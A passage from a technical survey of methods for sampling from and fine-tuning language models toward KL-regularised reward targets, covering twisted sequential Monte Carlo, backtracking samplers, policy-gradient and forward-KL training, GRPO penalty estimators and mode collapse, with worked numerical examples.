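| A guide that almost rules out a | 0.01 | 288 | 2.42 |

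Each row averages to 5.277. But in the last row, 99 runs in 100 give 2.42, so a developer who made twenty runs would probably get the same wrong estimate every time. Ẑ is unbiased, but its logarithm is not, and the particle that the algorithm returns follows the target only approximately for finite K, as with importance resampling.

### Learning the guide

Zhao and colleagues train the twist by contrastive twist learning. For each length t, they minimise the forward KL from the target's distribution over beginnings of that length to the distribution that the twist implies, which is proportional to π_ref(s|x)ψ(s). The downhill direction for the twist's parameters is

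E_target[∇ log ψ(s)] − E_ψ[∇ log ψ(s)]

where the second average is over the distribution implied by the current twist. Training raises the twist on beginnings of good outputs and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist favours. They choose forward KL because a twist that wrongly discards a promising beginning does more harm than one that keeps a bad beginning for too long.

The method needs samples from the target distribution, which the developer lacks at the start. Rejection sampling can sometimes supply them slowly during training, and the learned twist then makes later generation fast. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues weight outputs from the current sampler by their true rewards. If that sampler never produces a good output, there are no good examples to train on.

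Soft Q-learning instead penalises the squared difference between the two sides of the soft value recursion. It can learn from any partial output and needs no samples from the target distribution, but each estimate depends on the estimate one token later. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, observe that this trains the guide to make consistent estimates from one step to the next, whereas regression on final rewards trains it to predict the final reward accurately.

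Two other methods turn the problem into classification. SIXO, by Lawson and colleagues (2022), trains a classifier to tell beginnings of target outputs from beginnings of reference outputs. The ideal classifier's odds equal W(s)/Z, which in the example is 0.74 after a and 1.74 after b. FUDGE, by Yang and Klein (2021), needs only reference outputs. It estimates from a partial output the probability that the finished text will have the desired property. For a target that conditions on success, that probability is exactly the right guide for choosing the next token.

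For a KL-penalised target, the equivalent of FUDGE is to predict exp(r/β) by least squares. This is correct in principle, but for rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, exp(r/β) ranges from 1 to about 22,000, so a few successes dominate the fit. Predicting r itself is much more stable, but it reintroduces the average-reward error.

A developer can also estimate W(s) during generation, without a trained guide, by sampling a few continuations of each candidate. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) shows that a recent method by Ji and colleagues for sampling from the power distribution works this way. The method is a form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. It is approximate because it estimates W(s), considers only the k most likely candidates and extends the text in blocks.

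### How well guided sampling works

Zhao and colleagues first tested how well different methods sample a rare event. They used a small model trained on children's stories and targeted stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one, and importance sampling from the reference model generally found none. Adding resampling with a learned twist gave tight estimates of log Z with enough particles, and using the twist in the proposal gave equally tight estimates with orders of magnitude fewer. Once the twist was in the proposal, resampling made no difference.

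They then measured the distance between the target and a single guided output, without resampling. The tasks were writing toxic stories, writing one-star reviews with GPT2-Medium, and infilling, where the model writes 15 tokens that lead up to a given 10-token continuation. For comparison, they trained models directly with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that minimises reverse KL here, and with DPG, which minimises forward KL. Each cell gives reverse KL, then forward KL.

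| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

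Contrastive learning was the best way to learn a twist on the first two tasks, where the training samples from the target were approximate. Infilling has exact samples, because any text the model has written contains a correct infill for its own ending. DPG did best on that task, followed by SIXO and then contrastive learning, but none of the guided methods came close to the infilling target. The models were tiny by present standards, and the outputs were short.

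Experiments on newer models mostly measure how well a scorer ranks partial solutions. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compared five learned scorers in beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial outputs and drops the rest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH500, the paper's own scorer reached 50–54% at the settings with the smallest search budget, one trained only on final outcomes reached 49–51%, and the weakest reached about 44%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) ran a similar test with Qwen3 models. Its scorer, which learns from both steps and outcomes, beat an outcome-only scorer by 4.9% at the widest search with the larger scoring model, but the outcome-only scorer was otherwise competitive. These results don't show which scorer would sample the target distribution best, since beam search would miss the target even with a perfect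 scorer.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested sampling directly. The target was the output of Qwen3-0.6B under a different prompt, which let the researchers draw exact samples and compute the perfect guide. Sequential Monte Carlo came closer to the target than best-of-N, and its error rose when they made the guide less accurate.

On mathematics problems, a more accurate guide did not always give better results. With 32 particles and a 7-billion-parameter guide, sequential Monte Carlo matched or beat best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, though the two methods did not use equal computation, since the guide scores every step in sequential Monte Carlo but only finished answers in best-of-32. When Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the guide separated good from bad steps on ten of these problems, guides further from the true W often led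 to more correct answers. They suspect that a sharp guide removes wrong partial solutions more effectively but also loses some correct ones. Losing correct ones distorts the target distribution but does no harm if the user needs only one correct answer.

### How errors grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues give a simple example of a good guide that produces bad samples. The reference model writes H letters, each equally likely to be *a*, *b* or *c*, and the target excludes every text containing a *c*. The correct sampler therefore chooses *a* and *b* with equal probability. If the guide is exact except that it overrates texts ending in *a* by 10%, guided sampling chooses *a* 52.4% of the time.

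Over 100 letters the bias is barely noticeable. The expected number of *a*'s is 52.4 instead of 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and the total variation distance from the target is about 0.19. Over 10,000 letters the expected number is 5,238 instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, and the distance is about 0.98. The guide's error never exceeds 10% for any text, but the sampler repeats the error at every letter and cannot revise earlier choices.

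A guide that lags behind generation can fail to steer it at all. In the second example, the reward is the fraction of 1s in a string of random bits, and the guide is correct but one bit behind. Its value is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it gives no information about the bit the model is choosing, so guided sampling is identical to sampling from the reference model. The reverse KL to the target grows by 0.12 nats per bit.

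Zhu and Lu bound this growth using the guide's one-step error ε, the largest relative gap between the guide's value for a partial output and the average of its values one step later. After t steps, the distribution of a single guided output is within 2tε of the target in total variation. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 after 1,000 tokens would require an ε of 0.00005 or less, and no learned guide is likely to be that accurate on every text.

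Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors do not accumulate this way if the guide is the exact W for some other reward, because guided sampling then produces exactly that reward's target distribution. They suggest that this explains why guides built implicitly from a language model's own probabilities seem to work better token by token than guides trained by regression.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the sampler delete tokens. Their method, VGB, is a random walk on the tree of all partial outputs. From a partial output s, the walk gives each one-token extension sa the weight π_ref(a|x,s) Ŵ(sa), where Ŵ is the imperfect guide, as in ordinary guided sampling. It gives the text with the last token of s deleted the weight Ŵ(s). At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2, which ensures convergence, and otherwise moves with probability proportional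 to these weights.

For the link between s and sa, multiplying the weight at each end by the reference probability of the text there gives the same link weight in both directions, π_ref(sa|x) Ŵ(sa). In the long run, the walk therefore spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. If the true reward is available at the end, a finished output's only link has weight π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β), so finished outputs appear in exactly the target's proportions, regardless of the guide's errors about partial outputs.

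In the four-answer example with average reward as the guide, the walk moves from the start to *a* 30.7% of the time instead of 54.6%. With an exact guide, half of its moves from *a* would go back to the start, but with this guide only 24% do, because *a*'s continuations score higher than the guide's value for *a*. The walk enters *a* too rarely but also goes back from it too rarely, and the two errors cancel.

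Their main theorem assumes that the guide is within a factor 1 + ε of W for every partial output and that the reward at the end is exact. After a number of steps of order

H² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ)

up to logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and given that it is, its distribution is within δ of the target in total variation. A constant error in the guide therefore costs a constant factor in time and no accuracy. Getting a finished output takes about H restarts, so the total cost is of order H³, which a modification reduces to H². For a 1,000-token answer, H² is a million steps even before the constants. Moving in blocks of 50 tokens would reduce it to 400, although each step would then cost more.

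Learned guides will not satisfy that assumption everywhere. A second theorem requires only that Ŵ/W and W/Ŵ each average at most 1 + ε over the target's outputs, and it does not need the exact reward, but its guarantee is much weaker. For all but a fraction δ of the target's outputs, the sampler gives each output at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of its target probability. With H = 100, δ = 0.1 and small ε, that is about 1/48,000. The number of steps also rises to order H⁵/δ⁴.

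Even with the first theorem, some slightly wrong guides are unusable. A one-step error of 1%, always in the same direction, compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens and keeps growing with length. Zhu and Lu prove that in the worst case any sampler with one-step error ε needs time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3) for T steps. Backtracking stops the sampler from amplifying bounded errors in the guide, but it can't help when the errors grow with length.

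Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained guides on small problems. On the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the target than ordinary guided sampling, and its advantage grew with length. On balanced-bracket strings, no setting of either of two block-based methods beat it on both accuracy and diversity. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for ordinary guided sampling. The two methods were about equal in the types of object tested and in the share of distinct tests. The same model also wrote sentences without the letter *e*, using a simple rule instead of a trained guide, and GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent.

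These gains mostly required more computation. The experiments also stopped each walk at the first finished output. The theorems do not cover this stopping rule, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the result. In the four-answer example with the average-reward guide, it gives answer *a* a probability of 0.385, only about a third of the way from the 0.307 of ordinary guided sampling to the correct 0.546.

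### Particles or backtracking

Sequential Monte Carlo can also correct an imperfect guide, by adding particles instead of steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that with N particles drawn from the reference model, the total variation distance from the target is at most

√(H² C (D + 1)/N)

where C is the largest ratio of target to reference probability for any single token, and D bounds the chi-squared divergence between the true and guided distributions over partial outputs. With a perfect guide, C = 2 and 100 tokens, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes two million particles. The bound is probably loose, but some growth is real. Even with a perfect guide, the number of particles must grow at least like √H, although one guided output would then be exact. The resampling itself adds noise, and a version that accepts or rejects each extension separately avoids the problem.

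Particles run in parallel, so the waiting time grows in proportion to H, whereas a backtracking walk must take H² or more steps in sequence. In Zhu and Lu's comparison, for guides with one-step error of order 1/T, sequential Monte Carlo takes total time of order T²/δ and backtracking takes T³ log(1/δ), leaving out other factors. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore takes less total time for long outputs with moderate accuracy, while backtracking takes less when δ must be very small. Zhu and Lu also generate whole guided outputs and accept or reject each with a Metropolis–Hastings step. This method has the same dependence on T and δ as backtracking and, unlike the block version of VGB, needs no advance estimate of the guide's error.

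Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of particles needed by any particle method that chooses its partial outputs without using the guide's values at later steps. If the guide is wrong by a constant factor, this number grows at least as fast as log H/log log H. That rate is very slow, and nobody knows whether any particle method achieves it.

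## Training a model by minimising a divergence

All the sampling and steering methods above need extra computation for every new prompt. Training does its extra computation once, adjusting the model's parameters until a single ordinary output is approximately a sample from π*. Statisticians call this amortised inference. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) generated 512 outputs at each of 200 training steps, or 102,400 in all. A sampler that draws 1,024 outputs per question would generate that many for 100 questions, although training also has to compute gradients. However, drawing more samples from a trained model does not correct its errors.

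Training also requires a divergence between the model π and the target π* that gradient steps can reduce. The usual choices are the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), and the forward KL, KL(π*‖π).

### The reverse KL gradient

Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the parameters of the trained model π. Substituting the formula for the target gives

KL(π‖π*) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β] + log Z(x)

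The parameters affect both the quantity inside the average and the distribution over which the average runs. The first effect contributes E[∇log π], which is zero, because it equals Σ∇π and the probabilities always sum to one. The second effect, with ∇π rewritten as π∇log π, leaves

∇KL(π‖π*) = −(1/β) E[(r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) ∇log π(y|x)]

Z drops out because it does not depend on the parameters. A developer can therefore sample rollouts, subtract β times the log-ratio from each reward, and raise the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to the result. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, applied to a penalised reward.

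Since E[∇log π] is zero, subtracting the same number, called a baseline, from every penalised reward leaves the average gradient unchanged but can make gradient estimates much less noisy. In the four-answer example, the log-ratios are zero at the first update and the average reward is 0.175. With that average as the baseline, the factors multiplying ∇log π are −0.175 for A, 0.325 for B and 0.825 for C and D. At the target, the penalised reward is β log Z for every output, so with β log Z as the baseline each rollout contributes nothing to the gradient.

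PPO reuses a batch of rollouts for several updates. It multiplies each token's advantage (penalised reward minus baseline) by ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. GRPO does the same, but its baseline is the average reward of a group of rollouts for the same prompt, whereas PPO usually trains a second network to estimate it.

### How PPO and GRPO change the target

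PPO and GRPO both clip ρ. Once a token with a positive advantage has ρ above 1 + ε, or one with a negative advantage has ρ below 1 − ε, it stops contributing to the gradient. On the first update after sampling, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect, so clipping limits how far one batch can move the model but does not by itself define a new target. In a simplified PPO that clips whole outputs and resets its reference every round, Huang and colleagues show that clipping reduces the number of samples needed when importance weights could be large. For rewards between −R and R, the lower threshold must be at most exp(−2R/β) and the upper at least exp(2R/β) to guarantee that each round's target is not clipped. These bounds are 0.14 and 7.4 when R = β = 1. Tighter thresholds can stop a round before it reaches its target.

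GRPO's baseline includes the rollout being scored, which has the minor effect of shrinking the average reward gradient by a fraction 1/n for a group of n. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about √(p(1−p)) for a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p. In its usual form, the KL penalty is a separate term that is not divided, so its effective strength relative to the reward is β√(p(1−p)). If β is 0.25, this strength falls from 0.125 for a prompt with a 50% success rate to 0.025 at 99%, so the penalty weakens as the model improves. In the pass-or-fail version of the example, the stated objective is highest at a 74% success rate, but no success rate below 100% balances the reward against the weakened penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues turn off the division by the standard deviation.

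Mistakes in the penalty's gradient can change the target even more. Let ℓ be the log-ratio of a sampled output. Subtracting βℓ from the reward and treating it as a constant gives the correct gradient. Adding βℓ to the loss and differentiating it gives β∇log π, whose average is zero, as Korbak and colleagues note in a footnote. A program with this error adds noise to the gradient instead of a penalty, even though the KL it logs at every step looks plausible.

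GRPO's usual estimator of the penalty is exp(−ℓ) + ℓ − 1. It is never negative and its average is exactly KL(π‖π_ref). But differentiating it on fresh rollouts gives, on average,

−Σ π_ref(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)

which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the penalty with its arguments swapped. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero then gives a different optimum,

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (c − r(x,y))

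where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-answer example this gives A 17%, B 12%, C 57% and D 14%, compared with 13%, 35%, 41% and 10% under π*. Most programs apply the estimator to each token, which produces a similar error at every position.

### Training without a penalty

Some developers set β to zero and maximise the reward alone, as Kruszewski and colleagues do by default in their comparisons. Every distribution over passing outputs is then optimal, so which one the model learns depends on the path training takes.

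Exact mirror descent steps would keep C four times as likely as D. Ordinary gradient ascent does not. Suppose that C and D pass, A and B fail, and the model has one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient raises the score of a correct answer at a rate equal to its probability times the failure rate. C's score therefore rises four times as fast as D's at first, and the gap widens as C becomes more common. Following exact gradients in very small steps gives:

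| Success rate | D's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 5% (start) | 20% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 87% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

Answer D nearly disappears even though it is as good as C and the gradients contain no noise. In a real network the answers share parameters, so D could disappear at quite a different rate.

### Forward KL and importance weights

The gradient of the forward KL is an average over the target's outputs:

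∇KL(π*‖π) = −E_target[∇log π(y|x)]

With samples from the target, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Without them, a developer can draw from some other model q and correct with importance weights:

∇KL(π*‖π) = −E_q[(π*(y|x)/q(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x)]

Z does not drop out here because it is part of π*. With a single prompt, an error in Z only rescales the step size, but with many prompts it changes how much weight each prompt gets.

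Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) named this method the distributional policy gradient (DPG) in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. Training had difficulty converging when they sampled from the model being trained, probably because the sampling distribution kept changing. They therefore held q fixed and replaced it only when the trained model had become better. They tested DPG on strings of 30 binary digits containing a fixed pattern, where they could also fine-tune on exact samples from the target. DPG and fine-tuning on exact samples ended within 2% of each other in cross-entropy, on average, at every dataset size.

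Khalifa and colleagues (2021) used DPG to control the content of text from pretrained language models, and replaced q only when the estimated forward KL had fallen. Their model for generating biographies, which was the proposal model in the rejection sampling experiment described earlier, remained far from its target distribution, so DPG can leave a large gap between a model and its target on ordinary text.

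Noise is part of the problem. If q and π both equal the reference model in the four-answer example, the weights are 0.19 for A, 1.40 for B and 10.3 for C and D. All are positive, so every sampled answer gets pushed up, including A, and A becomes less likely only because the other answers are pushed up more. Korbak and colleagues subtract π/q, which changes the factor to (π* − π)/q without changing the average gradient. A's factor is then −0.81. They report better stability and sample efficiency on ten tasks, including making a model use a word that had appeared in one text in 100,000. The subtraction still requires Z, but Z is constant during training, so they can average its estimates over all batches.

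Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, found the gradient still too noisy for learning from human feedback. They normalise within each batch instead. For outputs y₁ to yₙ from q, let aᵢ be proportional to π_ref(yᵢ|x) exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β)/q(yᵢ|x) and bᵢ to π(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x), each scaled to sum to one over the batch. The update follows

Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

and Z cancels. For a batch of A, A, B and C drawn at the start of training, the factors are −0.23, −0.23, −0.13 and 0.60. B's factor is negative although the target gives B more probability than the reference model does, because the batch happens to contain C. This looks like a bias, and as an estimate of the forward KL gradient it is one. But Pandey and colleagues prove that the update is an unbiased gradient of another divergence, the average KL between the a's and the b's, which is zero only when π equals π*. If the network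 cannot represent π*, the best fit under this divergence can differ from the forward KL's, and it depends on n and q. They report better results than direct preference optimisation on summarisation and dialogue.

*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues against negative factors. They push down an output's log-probability, which has no lower limit, so the loss can become unstable. The paper's method, VAR, fine-tunes on outputs from the reference model with the weights exp(r/β)/Z, which are always positive. This is forward KL training with q = π_ref.

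VAR's weak point is its estimate of Z. For prompt xᵢ, Du and colleagues average exp(r(xᵢ,yⱼ)/β) π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ) over the outputs yⱼ for all the prompts in the batch. They wrongly assume that these outputs are spread uniformly over all possible texts. An answer to a different prompt usually has a negligible probability given xᵢ, which leaves only the term for yᵢ. Then exp(r/β) appears in both the numerator of the weight and the estimate of Z, so it cancels and the reward hardly affects the weight. Du and colleagues report an average gain of 7.16% over direct preference optimisation and convergence more than five times as fast as GRPO's, but given this estimate of Z, the gains are poor evidence that VAR approximates π*.

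### Filtering rounds and expectation maximisation

A simpler recipe is to sample from the model, keep the outputs that pass, fine-tune on them and repeat. This is an instance of expectation maximisation, a general method for fitting a model with an unobserved variable, which here is the output y. The quantity it increases is log E_π[exp(r/β)], and each round has two steps:

1. The E-step forms the distribution q ∝ π exp(r/β) from the current model π. For a pass-or-fail reward and β near zero, this means keeping the outputs that pass.
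2. The M-step fits the model to q by minimising KL(q‖π), which is supervised fine-tuning on what was kept.

The first round of fine-tuning on filtered samples is forward KL training towards π*. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on filtered samples from the base model is DPG with a fixed sampler. Later rounds have a different target if they sample from the updated model, because the quantity being increased does not include π_ref. With soft weights, exact rounds follow the mirror descent sequence, and the distribution sharpens indefinitely. With a hard filter, an exact second round would change nothing, but real rounds use finite samples. In the pass-or-fail example, 100 rollouts do not include D 37% of the time. When that happens, the model trains only on C, and D is rarer at the start of the next round.

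Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, address prompts where no attempt passes, so the filter keeps nothing. The same network serves as a teacher, which receives written feedback on an attempt, such as an error message, and as a student, which receives only the prompt. The E-step trains the teacher to favour successful attempts, and the M-step moves the student towards the teacher's next-token probabilities. The paper calls this expectation maximisation, but its M-step minimises KL(student‖teacher), the reverse of the usual direction, so the standard guarantee of improvement does not apply. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on scientific reasoning and code, but did worse on difficult mathematics and when starting from a base model.

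### When the network cannot match the target

If a network can represent π* and training reaches the optimum, the choice of divergence makes no difference to the result. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that the target gives three answers probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and that the network can represent only two distributions:

| Candidate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.58 | 1.24 |
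| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Reverse KL training would select the first candidate, which rarely produces one of the two good answers. Forward KL training would select the uniform candidate, which produces the third answer one time in three, although that answer should be rare. If the third answer were a dangerous instruction, the first candidate would be preferable.

Reverse and forward KL belong to the family of f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio π/π* over the target. The gradient of any of them is

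E_π[f′(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x)]

where f′ is the derivative of f. Training therefore pushes each sampled output up by −f′. Kruszewski and colleagues use α-divergences, for which the push is

((π*/π)^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

This gives the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. The next table compares the pushes on an output whose probability is wrong by a factor of 100.

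| Divergence | Model's probability 100 times too low | Model's probability 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (α = 0) | +99 | −0.99 |
| Squared Hellinger distance (α = 0.5) | +18 | −1.8 |
| Reverse KL (α = 1) | +4.6 | −4.6 |

Forward KL strongly increases the probability of outputs the model is missing, but the model rarely samples these outputs, so the gradient consists of rare, large updates. Kruszewski and colleagues found that training was unstable at small values of α unless the bracketed term was limited, so they capped it at 10. The cap reduces the noise by weakening the updates for the outputs the model misses most. In the three-answer example, the preferred candidate changes from the uniform one to the narrow one near α = 0.89.

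### Imitating best-of-N

A developer can also train a model to imitate the best-of-N distribution, so that one output replaces N. Let F(y) be the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score below y. If no rewards tie and each output is individually unlikely, best-of-N returns y with probability about N F(y)^(N−1) π_ref(y|x), and the reverse KL to this distribution is

KL(π‖π_ref) − (N − 1) E[log F(y)] − log N

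Minimising the reverse KL divergence to the best-of-N distribution, which comes from drawing N samples from the original model and keeping the one with the highest reward, is equivalent to KL-penalised reinforcement learning with log F(y) as the reward and a penalty coefficient of β = 1/(N − 1). Here F(y) is the probability that a sample from the original model scores no higher than y. Variational best-of-N, by Amini and colleagues, uses this approach. BOND, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, combines the forward and reverse KL to the same distribution.

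Like best-of-N, the new reward depends only on an output's rank, and it flattens near the top. With N = 16, moving from the median to the 99th percentile multiplies an output's weight by about 28,000, but moving from there to the 99.9th percentile multiplies it by only 1.15. The trained model therefore mostly learns to avoid mediocre outputs. F has to be estimated from samples of the reference model, and a small sample cannot distinguish the best outputs from one another.

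### Why trained models lose variety

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often solve more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but fewer when both are allowed hundreds of attempts. Researchers disagree about whether the divergence, the target or the objective causes this.

Kruszewski and colleagues blame reverse KL. They explicitly define the target as the reference model conditioned on a correct answer, and train towards it with different values of α. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Training used about 10,000 problems, and testing used 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. GRPO without a penalty raised first-attempt success well above the base model's, but the base model had overtaken it by the 16th attempt. Training with α = 0.25 solved more problems within 256 attempts than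 any other method tested, and first-attempt success was still considerably higher than the base model's. With α = 0.995 or higher, first-attempt success matched that of the reinforcement learning methods.

Training with GRPO or with α = 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy for the model, but it could no longer solve some others in 256 attempts. On one problem, the model trained with GRPO produced sixteen identical proofs. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable in 256 attempts.

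The experiment shows that the training rule matters, since the target was the same for every α. It is weaker evidence against reverse KL itself, because at α = 0.999 a correct proof whose probability is 1,000 times too low gets a weight only 0.7% larger than one whose probability is right. The update is then almost the same as the penalty-free rule that eliminated D in the four-answer example, as Kruszewski and colleagues' derivation implies. They also ran GRPO with β = 0.1, which has a genuine reverse KL target, and it too lost only three problems. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether α changes the best model the network can reach or only the path towards it, and suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training. All the results come from one task and one base model.

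*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also identifies reverse KL as the cause, but changes the penalty instead of the training loss, replacing KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π) or another f-divergence. Using KL(π_ref‖π) gives the same optimum that GRPO's estimator produces unintentionally. If rewards span a range R, every output keeps at least β/(R + β) of its reference probability, which is a fifth in the four-answer example. The ordinary KL penalty has no comparable floor and can reduce a bad answer's probability by a factor of nearly exp(R/β). But C stays four times as likely as D under both penalties.

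GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the preprint of the 2026 paper discussed at the start. They argue, from mathematics and experiments, that the intuition about mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences does not transfer to penalties, because changing the penalty changes the target. The narrow targets they find with weak penalties and equal rewards tend to occur under either direction of KL. Making C and D equally likely requires changing the target, for instance by giving D a bonus of β log 4, or 0.35. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA that modifies training to define a target with several modes.

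Part of the disagreement is about what counts as lost variety. The filtered target is ideal for Kruszewski and colleagues, who want to keep the solutions that the base model already produces in their original proportions. It does not suit GX-Chen and colleagues, because they want good answers to be likely even where the base model rarely produces them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses another definition. It proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives some probability to every output that has some under the reference model, and describes this as preventing mode collapse. The optimum does preserve the reference model's support, but an answer with a probability of 10^−20 would almost never be sampled.

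*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing it. If the update treats this quotient as a constant, the gradient becomes Σ r(y)∇log π(y|x), the same as in forward KL training towards a target proportional to the reward. For the four answers, that target is 0%, 20%, 40% and 40%. C and D are now equal, but the target doesn't depend on the reference model, so for open-ended text an odd string that passes the checker would get as much weight as a natural answer. The paper adds a KL penalty to control how closely the model follows the reference.

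### Losing coverage with exact gradients

A model can also lose good answers during training, even though the target distribution includes them. Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which the probability of a best answer falls almost to zero while expected reward rises. The problem has exact gradients and a separate parameter for every output, so neither sampling noise nor a limited network can explain the failure. The failure occurs at any KL penalty strength weak enough to permit a near-optimal reward.

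Training can make the best answer less likely. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, with one adjustable score each. The average reward is 0.64. Each score changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and that average, which is 0.036 for the best answer and 0.156 for the second. After renormalising, the second answer's probability grows at a relative rate of 0.116, while the best answer's shrinks at 0.004. The second answer gains more because the model samples it more often. A penalty on divergence from the reference cannot prevent this at the start, because its gradient is zero when the model equals the reference. In Huang and colleagues' construction, the penalty pulls the model back significantly only after the loss has become exponentially large.

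By then the gradient is also nearly zero, because the model almost never produces the best answer, and an answer that rare contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Training looks finished because the reward curve is flat, but the reward is still well below its maximum.

With reference resets, the penalty can stay strong in each round, so the model never moves far from a distribution that still covers the best answers. For models with fixed features and adjustable weights, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of gradient steps needed by a version of PPO with resets grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, which may be too few to reach the accuracy that the theory requires.

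The guarantee is also narrower than "coverage" might suggest. If every round is accurate enough, for most prompts (at least 79% for 100 rounds) the model keeps at least half of its original probability of giving one of the best answers. The guarantee applies to the best answers as a group, so a model that always answered C and never D would satisfy it.

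## Removing, learning or fixing the normalising constant

Another family of training methods starts from the target's formula instead of the gradient of a divergence. Taking the logarithm of the formula and multiplying by β gives

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x)

For every output, β times the target's log-ratio equals the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A developer can therefore train the model by regression, penalising the squared gap between the two sides:

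L = E[(r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²]

In the four-answer example, β log Z is 0.416, so the right-hand side is −0.416 for A, 0.084 for B and 0.584 for C and D. Dividing by β gives log-ratios of −1.66, 0.34 and 2.34. An output should gain probability if its reward exceeds β log Z and lose probability otherwise.

The loss contains the normalising constant Z, which is usually unknown. A developer can cancel Z by comparing two outputs, learn it along with the model, or change the reward so that Z has a known value.

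### Why the data can come from anywhere

The target satisfies the equation for each output separately, so its loss is zero whichever outputs the loss is averaged over. If the data cover every output and the network can represent the target, the target is the only minimum. The outputs may come from an old version of the model, a different model or a person. Policy gradients need outputs sampled from the current model, or a correction when the outputs come from another source.

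Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that the equation holds for each output because the model's own choices completely determine the text. If the model calls a tool that returns random results, the equation no longer holds for each run, and they believe that such losses then need modification.

When the outputs do come from the current model, the value of Z hardly matters. Treating the sampled outputs as fixed, the gradient of the squared loss is

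∇L = −2β E[(r − β log Z − β log(π/π_ref)) ∇log π]

Here β log Z acts as a baseline, as Matrenok and colleagues note about their own loss. Replacing it with any other constant would give the same average gradient, which is 2β² times the reverse KL gradient.

With data from elsewhere, a wrong constant changes the result. Suppose the four answers appear equally often in the data and the developer sets Z to 1 instead of 5.277. The probabilities that would fit the loss perfectly then sum to 5.277, which is impossible. The valid probabilities with the lowest loss are A 20%, B 30%, C 32% and D 18%, while the target is 13%, 35%, 41% and 10%. C and D no longer have 4-to-1 odds, although their rewards are equal.

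### Subtracting the equation for two outputs

Z is the same for every output to a given prompt, so subtracting one output's equation from another's removes it:

β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

C's reward is 1 higher than A's, so at β = 0.25 their log-ratios must differ by 4. This multiplies the odds of C against A by e⁴, from 0.057 to 3.12.

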